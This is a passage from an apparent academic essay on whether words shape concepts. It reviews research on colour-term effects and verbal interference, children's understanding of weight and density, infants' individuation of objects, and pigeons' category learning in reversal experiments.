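Witthoft, Winawer and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of language on color discriminability*, had already used the same arrangement of squares with English speakers at the boundary between blue and green, where a verbal task also interfered with discrimination. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the Russian study's condition without a second task in two experiments and found no advantage in either.

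Their first experiment compared 17 Russian speakers in Aberdeen with 18 other students. It used 15 of the original 20 shades, because the monitor could not produce the rest, but gave each pair 40 trials instead of four. All the Russian speakers had learned a second language in early childhood, which might have weakened the effect. The preregistered second experiment therefore tested 20 people in Moscow who spoke only Russian or had learned English late. The Moscow group's estimated reaction time across the boundary was 567 milliseconds, and a model that ignored the boundary fitted the data just as well (p = 0.68).

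Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the original advantage came from the shades themselves. In their first experiment, people responded more slowly to pairs of dark blues, which fall within a single category. The Russian speakers in the 2007 study were slow overall, and slow responders tend to show exaggerated differences in reaction time. Some very slow responses to dark pairs could have raised their average for within-category trials, even if the words for blue had no effect.

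This explanation does not easily account for the effect of rehearsing digits. Russian speakers were even slower while rehearsing, so any disadvantage for dark pairs should have persisted or grown, yet the advantage across the boundary disappeared. Martinovic and colleagues did not repeat the verbal or spatial conditions, so we can't tell from their data whether the original pattern across the three conditions arose by chance.

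The sensitivity of their task is also uncertain. For comparison, the Moscow participants discriminated shades between light blue and green, a boundary where other researchers have found category effects. They were faster on average for pairs that crossed the boundary, but Martinovic and colleagues attribute this to slow responses to the bluer pairs, and including the boundary did not improve their model (p = 0.81). Because the task did not clearly detect this expected effect, it is weaker evidence against the disputed one.

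Other findings about colour words are similarly mixed. Two earlier studies reported stronger category effects in the right half of the visual field, which projects to the left side of the brain, where language is usually concentrated. Martinovic and colleagues list four studies that failed to reproduce this. They also describe an experiment on a colour boundary specific to Korean. The boundary did not affect the smallest difference people could detect but affected their responses to larger differences.

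In *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception*, Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009) measured brain potentials, which are electrical responses recorded at the scalp. Greek, like Russian, has separate words for light and dark blue, and they report that Greek speakers' brain responses distinguished the two more strongly and quickly than English speakers' did. Because the response is automatic, it is unlikely to depend on the deliberate naming that Pinker imagined. Words might still be involved, because a familiar colour term might also become active automatically.

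A difference between language groups also doesn't show whether the words or the difference in perception came first. Angela Brown, who studies colour vision, asks in BioEd Online's *seeing blues* whether Russians have a word for light blue because they see it as distinct, or the other way round. Rehearsing digits removed the advantage, which should not have happened if Russians simply saw the two blues as more distinct. The verbal condition is therefore the best reason to think that words were responsible, and the part of the study that most needs repeating.

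### What a verbal task disrupts

Researchers now use the method, known as verbal interference, to study much more than colour. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* applies it to how English and Mandarin speakers divide up events. According to that paper, differences between language groups have often, but not always, disappeared under verbal interference. When a difference disappears, most researchers infer that people were using words during the task.

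That inference holds only if the verbal task blocks the use of words and nothing else. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* questions this by comparing the method to talking on the phone while driving, which can impair a driver as badly as alcohol does, even with a hands-free set. This impairment doesn't show that people normally drive by talking to themselves, because the conversation also takes up attention. An effect of language might vanish under verbal interference for the same reason.

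Researchers therefore need a second task that is equally demanding but involves no words. Perry and Lupyan (2013), in *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language and thought*, describe a study in which verbal interference, but not non-verbal interference, disrupted performance on a false-belief task, which requires people to work out what someone with a mistaken belief will do. This suggested that reasoning about other minds depends on language. But when other researchers matched the two kinds of interference better for difficulty, both were similarly disruptive. Perry and Lupyan add that participants may put more effort into one task than the other, which is difficult to measure or control.

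By this standard, Winawer and colleagues' spatial task was a good control, since they had checked its difficulty in advance. But they had checked it with people who were doing nothing else, so remembering a grid and remembering a number could still interfere differently with a colour task.

Recent studies still handle the problem differently. In *Effect of verbal interference and response hand on hemisphere asymmetries* (2025), half the participants rehearsed six digits while judging whether faces were emotional or neutral, and the other half had no second task. That comparison alone cannot show whether any difference between the groups came from the loss of words or from the strain of doing two things at once. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (2026) reviews the most common form of verbal interference, in which people keep repeating a syllable, for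 example. Researchers use so many versions that, according to the review, choosing the right one is not always straightforward. The choice matters for silent naming because someone rehearsing digits silently can pause to name a picture more easily than someone who must keep repeating a syllable aloud.

### A control for silent naming

A test can still be linguistic when participants respond by pressing a key or moving a picture into a tray, because adults can name what they see. In Landes and Reuter's categorisation task, people could have supplied the word "planet" themselves even if the task had left it out. An experimenter has to make naming difficult during the test and show that any effect of doing so is specific to words.

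The Pluto speaker would repeat the sorting task under the three conditions of the colour study. Suppose that after reading about the astronomers' definition, she separates small round bodies on crowded orbits from the planets. The table gives hypothetical results for how she might then sort with and without a second task.

| No second task | Spatial task | Verbal task | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
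| New grouping | New grouping | Old grouping | She produced the new grouping by silently naming the pictures |
| New grouping | Old grouping | Old grouping | The new grouping takes effort, whether or not it depends on words |
| New grouping | New grouping | New grouping | The new grouping does not depend on naming at the time of the test |

The spatial task is necessary because suppressing an older idea may take effort, so any demanding second task might bring back the old grouping. Without the spatial task, an experimenter could mistake the old grouping's return for proof that the new one was only verbal.

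The experimenter would also have to score both second tasks, since a participant who ignores the digits can still name the pictures. A naming task under the same conditions would show whether the interference makes naming harder. A comparison that does not depend on words, such as telling round bodies from irregular ones, should remain easy throughout. If it becomes harder, the second task has made people worse at sorting in general.

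A new grouping that persisted through all this would be fairly good evidence that the speaker's thinking had changed along with her use of the word. It would not show that she acquired the grouping without words, because she learned it by reading and may have needed the words at first. Nor would it rule out the belief hypothesis, since a person can remember that planets clear their orbits without saying so to herself.

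## Children and infants: concepts tested before or apart from words

The adults in these experiments already had words for the things they sorted. Children learn words and concepts together, and a child may keep using the same word while the concept behind it changes. For example, a five-year-old might learn that steel is heavier than aluminium and conclude that any piece of steel must outweigh any piece of aluminium. She seems to be confusing weight, a property of an object, with density, a property of a material. A child might think of density as how heavy something is for its size. She may have both concepts and use "heavy" for each, as adults do when they call both a suitcase and lead heavy, or she may have a single concept that does not separate the two.

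If a child's confusion comes only from an ambiguous word, it should disappear in a task that does not use that word. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, gave 78 children aged three to nine a set of tasks that avoided words such as "heavier", then a set that used them. They call the first set non-verbal, but they explained the tasks aloud, so the tests were not strictly non-linguistic.

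### Size, weight and density

The researchers first checked whether children confuse weight with size. The children handled eight cubes, including some that were small but heavy and some that were large but light. They predicted which cubes would fit in a box and which would collapse a foam-rubber bridge. A child with a single concept of size and weight should have had most trouble with the small heavy cubes and the large light ones. But on the bridge task, children made errors on 10 per cent of these and 14 per cent of the other cubes. Most of the errors involved two cubes that were close to the weight needed to collapse the bridge.

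In the density task, the experimenter taught children to sort pieces of metal into a steel family and an aluminium family, and corrected them until they placed every practice piece properly. Yellow paper hid the metal on most of the practice pieces and on all ten test blocks, so children had to judge by weight and size. The two largest aluminium blocks outweighed the two smallest steel ones, so a child who sorted by weight alone would misplace some of these four. Those four blocks accounted for 85 per cent of all errors. In the table, a mixed pattern means a child sorted some of the four blocks by weight alone and allowed for size with others.

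| Age | Number of children | Sorted by density | Mixed | Sorted by weight | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 11% | 6% | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 18 | 0% | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| 5 | 18 | 22% | 50% | 28% | 0% |
| 6–7 | 12 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 8–9 | 12 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The confusion appeared even when nobody asked which block was heavier. An ambiguous word cannot easily explain this, because a child who had both concepts should have been able to keep them apart when sorting the blocks. Using the words made little difference at most ages. When the experimenter asked whether one cylinder was made of "a heavier kind of stuff" than another, none of the five-year-olds answered every question correctly, but three-quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds did.

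Across all the density tasks, 46 of the 78 children showed a pattern that Smith and colleagues attribute to a single undifferentiated concept. They conclude that the youngest children have a concept of weight that does not include density, that children add heaviness for size to this concept between five and seven, and that they separate weight from density at around eight or nine. The ages are less clear-cut than this suggests, since half of the three- and four-year-olds already showed the undifferentiated pattern overall.

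A single concept should also cause the opposite error, in which density interferes with judgements of weight. When a large cylinder outweighed a smaller one made of denser material, children did sometimes say the smaller one was heavier. Eleven children showed a pattern consistent with this interference, and eight of them were among the 46. This is weak support, because six or seven of the eleven would be expected to be among the 46 by chance.

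### One concept or two

Errors alone do not show that a child has a single concept for size and weight. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder asked young children to make a clay ball as heavy as a wax one, and the children made it the same size. Smith and colleagues found the same error with steel and aluminium in the children who had distinguished size from weight when they handled the cubes. They infer that these children had two concepts and a rough belief that size predicts weight. The children did not rely on this belief much, since most preferred to lift the objects when they could.

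To decide when a child has one concept instead of two, Smith and colleagues borrow an idea from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Seventeenth-century scientists in Florence had a single thermal concept that combined features of heat and temperature. Joseph Black separated the two in the eighteenth century, when he explained some phenomena by heat and others by temperature and stated laws relating them. By the same reasoning, a child has one concept of weight and density if she meets three conditions:

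- She never applies heaviness and heaviness for size separately and systematically.
- In some situations she applies both, haphazardly, to the same things.
- She has no beliefs that involve only one of them, or that relate one to the other.

A child who never judged heaviness for size at all would not meet these conditions. She would simply lack any concept of density.

Carey (1988) similarly argues in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* that four- and five-year-olds have a different concept of an animal from adults. Her evidence is that they typically do not realise that all animals have babies. On its own, this example is less convincing than the one about weight and density, because a child could have the adult concept without knowing this fact.

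Carey developed the account further in her book *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). A child who only gains a belief can state it using concepts she already has. When a new concept replaces an old one, she cannot state the new beliefs in the old terms, and several connected concepts change together. Interviews with some of the same children in the 1985 study suggest such a connected change. Three-quarters of the four- to six-year-olds said that a piece of Styrofoam weighed nothing, while three-quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said that it weighed a tiny bit, because "everything has to weigh something". The younger children understood weight as how heavy a thing feels, whereas the older ones were beginning to treat it as a property of all matter. It is hard to think of density as a property of a material until one accepts that every piece of the material has some weight.

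In the book, Carey uses the term "bootstrapping" for the process by which a new concept replaces an old one. Learners first pick up new words or symbols as placeholders, knowing how they relate to one another but little about what they stand for. They then give the placeholders content by analogy with something they already understand. For example, a drawing of dots crowded into boxes can represent weight packed into a given size. On this account, words and symbols help to build the new concept, so even a child who passes a wordless test of density may have needed words or symbols to acquire the concept.

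Sawyer could again describe this as a change in belief, but she would then have to say which property the younger child's concept was about. If the child used one concept for both weight and density, it is not clear why that concept should count as the adult concept of either.

### Hard tasks and missing concepts

Children might also fail because they cannot feel small differences in weight, or because the tasks require them to keep too much in mind. Smith and colleagues acknowledge both problems. When they asked children which of two cylinders was heavier, 89 per cent of the errors were answers that the two weighed the same, which they attribute to poor discrimination. Comparisons across sizes were also difficult. Children with a mixed pattern did better on the four difficult blocks if they had recently handled a block of similar size in the other metal. A useful comparison had come up an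 average of 1.8 turns before the blocks they sorted correctly and 3.1 turns before those they got wrong. A child who has a concept of density might still make such mistakes when the comparison is hard.

An illusion may have added to the problem, because the smaller of two equally heavy objects tends to feel heavier, as it did to many of the children. A child who says a small dense cylinder is heavier than a larger one may only be reporting how the two feel in her hands.

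Smith and colleagues reply that poor discrimination cannot explain everything, because children did not consistently make their errors on the pairs that felt closest in weight to adults. They also point to the task about heavier kinds of stuff, which used uncovered cylinders. Children could see the materials and had just learned that brass is heavier than aluminium when the pieces are the same size, so they did not have to judge by feel. This helped the oldest children, 75 per cent of whom judged consistently by density, compared with 33 per cent when they chose between pairs of covered blocks. It did not help the younger children. The second reply is stronger but not decisive, because the practice for that task never included a light object made of a dense material, so some children may have misunderstood the question.

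Letting children measure would make a failure harder to blame on the sense of touch. The Inquiry Project's *Inferring material composition from weight and size* describes a task from a school science curriculum in which students use a balance scale and a ruler to decide whether a covered cylinder could be brass, aluminium or plastic. In other interviews, the Inquiry Project asked young third graders whether a piece of clay could be too small to see. More than half said no, or said that such a piece would take up no space and weigh nothing. Many children may therefore reach the adult view of matter later than those in the 1985 study, most of whom attended a private school.

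### A duck, a ball and a screen

Infants cannot follow instructions like these, so psychologists often measure how long they look, because they tend to look longer at things they find new or unexpected. An experimenter shows an event and then one of two outcomes, only one of which would surprise an adult. If infants look longer at the surprising outcome, they probably expected the other. But they may also prefer one outcome for unrelated reasons, perhaps because two toys are more interesting than one. The experimenter therefore needs a baseline of how long infants look at similar outcomes when they have not seen the event.

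Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants’ Metaphysics*, used this method to test whether infants can tell how many objects there are from the kinds they see. A toy duck came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a ball did the same on the other side. Adults infer that there are two objects behind the screen. The experimenter then removed the screen to reveal either both toys or only one. In another condition, infants saw both toys at once before the event began. A later experiment tested infants of two ages with familiar objects, such as a bottle and a ball.

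The table gives mean looking times in seconds. Each row describes 16 infants, and the first two rows share a baseline from a separate group of 16.

| Age and event | Baseline, one object | Baseline, two objects | After event, one object | After event, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, toys shown one at a time | 8.3 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 months, both toys shown together first | 8.3 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
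| 10 months, familiar objects one at a time | 6.6 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| 12 months, familiar objects one at a time | 8.1 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

Infants normally preferred to look at two objects rather than one, so they succeeded if they lost this preference, even if they did not look significantly longer at a single object. Ten-month-olds who had seen the toys one at a time kept the preference, so they gave no sign of expecting two. Ten-month-olds who had seen both toys together lost it, as did 12-month-olds who had seen the objects only one at a time.

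The ten-month-olds had noticed that the toys were different. In another experiment, infants lost interest when they saw the same toy repeatedly, but not when two toys alternated. Even so, the infants who saw two toys did not seem to expect two objects. Xu and Carey suggest that ten-month-olds have a general concept of a physical object, which they track by its position and movement, but may not yet have concepts such as duck or ball that would let them recognize when they have met a second object. Carey (1994) argues in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?* that infants have the general concept very early, which Quine and Piaget had denied.

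Other tasks give similar results. In *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* (Xu, Carey and Welch, 1999), 12-month-olds treated a toy duck perched on a car as two objects. Ten-month-olds did so only if they had seen one move separately from the other. *Bases for object individuation in infancy* (Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor, 2000) measured how infants searched for hidden objects instead of looking time, and also found a change at around 12 months.

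Younger infants can succeed with other materials, however. Wilcox, Woods and colleagues (2006), in *Shake, Rattle, and … One or Two Objects?*, played two distinct sounds from behind a screen to infants aged four and a half months. The infants seemed to expect two objects when the sounds came from different rattles, but not when they were electronic tones. The failure at ten months may therefore depend on the task. One possible reason, according to *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, is that infants have difficulty keeping an object's features in mind once it is out of sight.

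### Whether words create the concept

Xu and Carey also asked parents which of the words for the familiar objects their infants understood. Thirteen 10-month-olds who knew at most one of the four words looked at two objects for 10.1 seconds and at one for 6.3 seconds. Ten others who knew two or three words looked at each outcome for 6.0 seconds, much as the 12-month-olds did. The difference was significant (p < 0.004), but the comparison relied on parents' guesses and cannot show whether the words or the concepts came first.

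*The role of language in acquiring object kind concepts in infancy* (Xu, 2002) tested the effect of words directly with nine-month-olds. Infants who heard a different label for each object seemed to expect two objects. Those who heard one label for both did not, and neither did those who heard two different tones, sounds or emotional expressions. Xu suggests that words serve as "essence placeholders". On this view, an infant who hears a new noun learns that there is a kind of thing to learn about before she knows what its members have in common. These placeholders resemble those in Carey's later account of bootstrapping.

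A more modest explanation is that two names direct attention to differences the infant can already see. Althaus and Westermann (2016) showed 80 ten-month-olds a series of objects. The infants treated the objects as one category when they saw them in silence or with a single label, but divided them into two categories when they heard two labels. This result fits both explanations.

Properties that infants cannot see provide a better test. In *Do Early Nouns Refer to Kinds or Distinct Shapes?*, ten-month-olds expected objects with different labels to make different sounds, and objects with the same label to make the same sound, whatever the objects looked like. Closer attention to appearance cannot explain why an infant would expect two identical-looking objects to sound different. But the result does not show that the words created a new concept. The infants may already have expected things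 to come in kinds, and used the names as evidence of which things belong together. Xu and Carey raised this possibility in 1996.

Two studies with older infants measured what they did with objects. Graham, Keates and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds’ Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task*, showed 36 infants an object with a hidden property and then let them try others. Infants who heard the same noun for all the objects expected the others to have the property too, but those who heard different nouns were less inclined to. Switzer and Graham (2017), in *14- to 16-Month-Olds Attend to Distinct Labels in an Inductive Reasoning Task*, compared different nouns with no label in 70 infants. Different nouns reduced the infants' attempts to produce a sound, but only with objects very similar in shape to the first, so this study supports a narrower effect.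 It also found no relation between performance and vocabulary among infants who heard the nouns. This does not support the idea that infants do better simply because they know more words, although these infants were older than Xu and Carey's and did a different task.

### Which concept an infant has

The 12-month-olds' success does not show which concept they used because, as Xu and Carey acknowledge, they might have told the bottle from the ball by kind or only by shape. The ten-month-olds may have failed because they had no view about the number of objects, or because they thought that one object kept changing between a duck and a ball. If they thought the object was changing, they should have been surprised to see two toys, but their preference for two could have hidden their surprise.

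*Why Not Just Features?* (2020) questions whether the successes show that infants count objects. Infants may learn from experience how features usually change in familiar events, and look longer when a change does not fit. The paper argues that if infants inferred the number of objects from differences in features, they should do so whichever features differed, yet they succeed with some and fail with others. This objection seems too strong, since an infant could have the concept of two objects and know only some of the differences that matter. A difference in shape, for example, shows that a ball and a bottle are two objects, but a hand can change shape and still be the same hand.

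An experimenter could separate kind from appearance by comparing a cup and a ball with two cups that differ just as much in shape and colour. If infants expected two objects only with the cup and ball, their concept would have to include more than shape and colour. But it might be a concept of things to drink from, or of things adults call "cup". If both apply to the same objects in an infant's experience, her looking times would be the same with either concept.

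## Pigeons and reversed rewards: a test of concepts without words

Pigeons never learn what anything is called, so psychologists can study how they group things without worrying that they are silently naming them. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland gave pigeons food for pecking when a photograph contained a person, and none when it did not. As Urcuioli recounts in *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence*, the people varied in number, size, position and clothing, but the birds soon pecked rapidly at the photographs of people and mostly left the others alone. They did much the same with photographs they had never seen.

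In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) extended this to trees, water and one particular woman, photographed over about a year. Each of 11 pigeons learned one of the three tasks. The pictures of water ranged from the Atlantic seen from the air to small puddles, and some of the pictures without water showed snow or ice. After about 75 training sessions, the researchers ran ten sessions with only new photographs. They estimated the probability that a bird would peck faster at a picture containing the target than at one without it. A bird that could not tell them apart would score 0.5. The average was 0.85 for trees, 0.79 for water and 0.79 for the woman, no worse than in sessions that mixed old and new pictures.

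These birds could tell the pictures apart and applied what they had learned to new ones, but they might have done this without treating trees as a class. Pigeons remember pictures well. Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues (1989) mention in *Teaching pigeons an abstract relational rule* that pigeons can learn even an arbitrary division of 80 slides within a dozen or so sessions. Memorizing slides isn't enough to sort new photographs, but a bird might sort them by their resemblance to ones it remembers.

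In *Concept Learning in Animals*, Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues (2008) review experiments that support this explanation. Pigeons pecked one of four keys to report whether a picture showed a cat, a flower, a car or a chair. Birds trained on one example of each chose correctly for 27 per cent of new pictures, when guessing would give 25 per cent. Birds trained on four examples of each reached 45 per cent, and those trained on twelve reached 62 per cent. A bird that remembers more pictures is more likely to remember one that resembles the new picture.

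A pigeon might also respond to features that trees tend to have, such as bark, branches and a certain shade of green. It would need to use several of them, because most of the birds in the tree experiment correctly ignored a vine on a wall and some celery. *Digital embryos*, a study of how pigeons categorise artificial shapes, says that pigeons add up separate features in roughly this way, with different birds attending to different parts. Urcuioli describes pigeons that learned one response for some flowers and another for the rest, and did the same with cats. When they made a mistake with a flower, they most often gave the response for the other flowers. This shows that flowers look alike to a pigeon, and that resemblance is enough to explain why it treats them alike.

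### When a change should spread

All these birds have concepts by Keller and Schoenfeld's 1950 definition, because they generalise within classes and discriminate between them. Herrnstein added a requirement in 1990, which Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues (2002) explain in *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*. If an experimenter changes the consequences of responding to some members of a class, the effect on the bird's responses should spread to the other members by more than their resemblance can explain.

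The psychologist Stephen Lea proposed a test of this kind in 1984. A pigeon first learns to peck at pictures of trees and ignore pictures of fish. The experimenter then retrains it on a few of the pictures to ignore the trees and peck at the fish. If the bird has a concept of each, it should now ignore the remaining trees and peck at the remaining fish, although it was only ever trained to do the opposite with them. According to Urcuioli, Lea called this "instance-to-category generalization".

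In an invented example, a pigeon gets food for pecking at ten pictures of berries and ten of lamps, but not for pecking at ten of stones and ten of boats. It learns to respond correctly to each picture 90 per cent of the time. The experimenter then reverses all the rewards, but shows only five of the berry pictures and five of the stone pictures until the bird responds correctly to these 90 per cent of the time. At that point, it has not seen the other 30 pictures since the reversal.

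If the bird has learned 40 separate responses, it has changed only ten of them and will be wrong about 90 per cent of the rest. If it has learned one response to things that look like berries and another to things that look like stones, it will be right about the other berries and stones but wrong about the lamps and boats. If it has grouped berries with lamps and stones with boats, it will be right about all the rest.

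Now suppose the experimenter reverses the rewards for berries and stones but not for lamps and boats. The bird sees the same ten pictures with the same results, so it will treat the other 30 as it did before. Only the correct responses to the lamps and boats are different. The table gives the predicted accuracy on the pictures that the bird has not seen since the reversal.

| What the bird has learned | Full reversal: other berries and stones | Full reversal: lamps and boats | Partial reversal: other berries and stones | Partial reversal: lamps and boats |
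|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pictures | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Features | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Classes | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

A full reversal keeps the same groups of pictures and changes only the response to each group. A partial reversal changes the groups themselves, so that lamps now belong with stones, and berries with boats. A bird that has learned the old classes has to break them up and form new ones to keep responding by class. Partial reversal is therefore closer to replacing a concept, and it should be harder than full reversal for such a bird. A bird that has learned each picture separately should find partial reversal easier, because it has to change 20 responses instead of 40.

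### One reversed feature

In 1990 von Fersen and Lea described pigeons that behaved like the learner of features. Eight pigeons had to use five cues at once to earn grain, and seven learned to, according to a summary by the website Behaviorist Book Club. The researchers then reversed one cue. The birds adjusted, but the other four cues still affected their choices as before. Von Fersen and Lea declined to call what the birds had learned a concept.

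That verdict depends on Lea's own standard. On the prototype theory, some features of a concept may count for more than others. Someone who learns that roundness is a poor guide to being a planet will give it less weight, but has no reason to change her mind about the other features. A prototype theorist could therefore say that the pigeons revised one part of a concept and kept the rest. The result is better evidence for the narrower claim that the birds did not treat the five cues as signs of a single class, where a change in one would mean a change in all.

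Pigeons have also failed with more natural categories. In 1989 Bhatt and Wasserman taught one group of pigeons to classify pictures as cats, flowers, cars or chairs, and another to classify the same pictures into arbitrary sets, then gave both groups further training. The Behaviorist Book Club's summary lists the finding as null. But failures on tests like Lea's are hard to interpret. A pigeon that has just learned to ignore a few trees has no evidence that the rule has changed for the others, which have always brought food. It might have a concept of a tree and treat the retrained ones as exceptions.

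### Classes that only reward holds together

In an experiment published in 1988, William Vaughan divided 40 slides of trees arbitrarily into two sets, so that no shared feature distinguished one set from the other. Pigeons got food for pecking at slides in one set but not the other, and Vaughan repeatedly reversed which set was rewarded. After many reversals, the pigeons needed to see only a few slides after each new one before they changed their response to the rest. Psychologists call the slides in such a set functionally equivalent, meaning that the bird responds to them in the same way, whatever they look like.

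Vaughan's result matches the prediction for a learner of classes, and it meets Herrnstein's condition about resemblance unusually well. But the birds acquired the ability only through the reversals, so the experiment shows that pigeons can form a class under this training and leaves open whether they had any class of trees before it began. Goodman (2011) used repeated reversals with a different task, in which pigeons had learned to judge whether two items were the same.

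Critics of Vaughan proposed that, with enough practice, a bird might learn to reverse its response to each familiar slide separately, without grouping the slides into classes. Hosokawa, Honda and colleagues (2018) tested this with two monkeys in *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories during group reversal task performance in monkeys*. A figure on a screen signalled whether juice or salty water was coming, so the monkey could lick or hold back. In each set of eight figures, four predicted juice and four predicted salty water, until the experimenters swapped the outcomes.

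The monkeys took more than 200 sessions to become quick at this. By then, after one unavoidable error at a reversal, one monkey got the remaining seven figures right in 87 per cent of sessions and the other did so in 91 per cent. The researchers then introduced figures that the monkeys had never seen, so practice with particular figures cannot explain the results that followed. After the first reversal of a new set, one monkey took an average of 2.4 rounds of eight trials to complete a round without error. The other took 2.0, the best possible score, since the first round always began with an error.

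Both monkeys took longer to learn larger sets of figures, which went up to 20, but set size had no significant effect on their performance just after a reversal. Hosokawa and colleagues take this as further evidence of categories, since a monkey that had to update every figure separately should have had more trouble with more figures. This part of the evidence is thin because it comes from 23 sessions with one monkey and 14 with the other.

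The monkeys recovered more slowly if the reversal came right after their first round without error. They then needed 3.8 and 4.3 rounds to recover, compared with 2.0 if they had practised for four more rounds before the reversal. The researchers infer that monkeys learn the figures one at a time and group them a little later.

These findings don't rule out that a monkey could learn a single rule, which is to reverse its previous response to every figure after a surprise. The rule would work with new figures and large sets, and it would work better once the monkey remembered its earlier responses well. Hosokawa and colleagues concede that the monkeys could in theory have reversed individual responses, though they think this unlikely with so many figures. The rule applies equally well to Vaughan's pigeons, because when one set always brings food and the other never does, swapping the sets and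 reversing every response produce the same behaviour.

### A relation that nobody trained

Jitsumori and colleagues looked for behaviour that reversal training does not directly teach. They divided eight patterns of lights into two sets of four, labelled A, B, C and D in each set. On every trial a pigeon chose between a pattern from one set and a pattern from the other, and only one of the sets brought food. The researchers first trained A and B together, reversing the rewards up to 20 times, and then C and D, with up to 15 reversals. Later they trained A with C and B with D, but never A with D or B with C.

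To test A and D, for example, the researchers let the pigeon learn which A pattern currently brought food, then added choices between the two D patterns. These test choices brought no food, so the bird could not learn from them. The researchers ran each test under both reward arrangements and averaged the scores. A bird that only remembered which D pattern had last brought food would be right under one arrangement and wrong under the other, averaging 50 per cent.

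Two of the four pigeons passed the test for A and D, whichever of the two they learned about first. They had learned that A went with B and B went with D, and they behaved as though A went with D. The same two birds did not fully pass for B and C, the other untrained relation, or even for C and D, which they had been trained on. A rule of doing the opposite with everything fits this pattern poorly because it should have worked for C as well, although the birds may have remembered C less well.

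The two successful birds were also the ones that had learned to cope with reversals. Late in training, they chose correctly on 76 to 88 per cent of the first 80 trials after a reversal, compared with 38 to 49 per cent for the other two. The evidence that pigeons can join pairs into a larger class therefore rests on one relation in two birds. Jitsumori and colleagues also describe a previously published experiment in which the patterns within each set looked alike. All five pigeons in that experiment formed classes of four, and four of the birds extended the classes to a pattern that looked quite different. Resemblance seems to help pigeons form a class, which they can then extend to things that do not resemble its members.

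### Keeping the classes or breaking them

Few experiments compare full and partial reversal directly. *Common Coding in Pigeons Assessed Through Partial Versus Total Reversals* (1991) reports three relevant ones. Pigeons learned that certain colours and certain lines led to the same event, such as food. The experimenters then reversed the rule for the colours, for the lines or for both.

Birds that had to reverse both colours and lines learned the new rule for lines faster than birds that had to reverse only the lines. From the table, we would expect this of birds that have learned classes. A bird that learned each item separately would gain nothing from having to reverse the colours too. In another experiment, birds reversed colours and lines together until they did so reliably, and then did significantly worse when they had to reverse only the lines.

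For colours, it made no difference whether the lines changed too. The paper suggests that a pigeon may remember both the colour and the line as the colour. If a line reminds the bird of its partner colour, the bird will be slow to change its response to the line while the colour still signals what it did before. A change in the colour alone causes no such conflict. On this account, the "class" is a colour with a line attached to it rather than a pair of equal members.

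The extra difficulty of partial reversal is evidence that an old grouping persists and interferes, but we can't tell from this what the bird has learned by the end. It might have formed new classes, or it might have stopped using classes and learned the items one by one. Either way, it would eventually get every item right.

A further change of reward could distinguish these outcomes. In the berries illustration, a bird that has learned the partial reversal pecks at lamps and stones and ignores berries and boats. The experimenter then stops rewarding lamps, keeps showing boats without food, and continues to reward some unrelated picture so that the bird does not stop pecking altogether. The bird's next response to stones and berries would depend on what it had learned from the partial reversal.

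| What the bird has after the partial reversal | Stones | Berries |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | Stops pecking | Still ignores them |
| The old classes, with exceptions | Still pecks | Still ignores them |
| Single pictures or features | Still pecks | Still ignores them |
| A rule of doing the opposite with everything | Stops pecking | Starts pecking |

Only a bird that now groups stones with lamps should stop pecking at the stones and go on ignoring the berries. Vaughan's pigeons needed many reversals to form their classes, so the experimenter would probably have to reverse the new sets many times first. A positive result would be good evidence that the bird had replaced one grouping with another, because its responses would change to fit the new grouping even for pictures left out of the latest training. Neither Vaughan nor Jitsumori and colleagues tried to break up an established class.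 Their experiments show that pigeons can acquire a grouping and keep it while their responses change, which is the pigeon's counterpart of the word hypothesis.

### Association or concept

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it has anything to do with concepts. Vaughan's slides had nothing in common except that they brought food at the same times. The sceptic says that a bird that links them for that reason has learned only an association.

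Urcuioli describes experiments that show how association could lead pigeons to treat different stimuli alike. A pigeon first learns to choose vertical stripes after a red light or a circle, and horizontal stripes after a green light or a dot. It then learns to choose blue after red and yellow after green. When shown the circle and offered blue and yellow, it tends to choose blue, although it was never trained to do so. In one version, some birds got food for choices that fitted these groupings, such as blue after the circle, and others only for the opposite choices. Over the first 16 trials, most birds in the first condition were very accurate, while those in the other scored at or below chance. The birds cannot simply have learned the answers during the test, because both conditions would then have produced similar scores.

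The psychologist Clark Hull proposed an explanation for this kind of transfer in 1939. Both red and the circle lead the bird to expect that it will choose vertical. When it learns to choose blue after red, it also learns to choose blue while expecting vertical. The circle produces the same expectation, so the bird chooses blue after the circle too, without needing any idea that red and the circle belong together. Zentall (1998), in *Symbolic representation in animals*, likewise attributes such effects to a common representation, which may represent whichever item the bird learned about first.

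The transfer also depends on the order of training. Urcuioli and colleagues taught other pigeons the same pairings, but introduced the circle and the dot only after the birds had finished learning about red and green. These birds showed no sign of having grouped the circle with red. A sceptic could fairly argue that a concept should not depend so much on when each pairing was taught.

Zentall and colleagues nevertheless count classes of this kind as concepts. As Urcuioli points out, people also group cars, boats and mopeds, which look very different, because they all transport people. Hull's account explains how such a class might work, but it doesn't rule the class out. If we turned out to group vehicles because they all raise the same expectations, few people would conclude that nobody has the concept of a vehicle.

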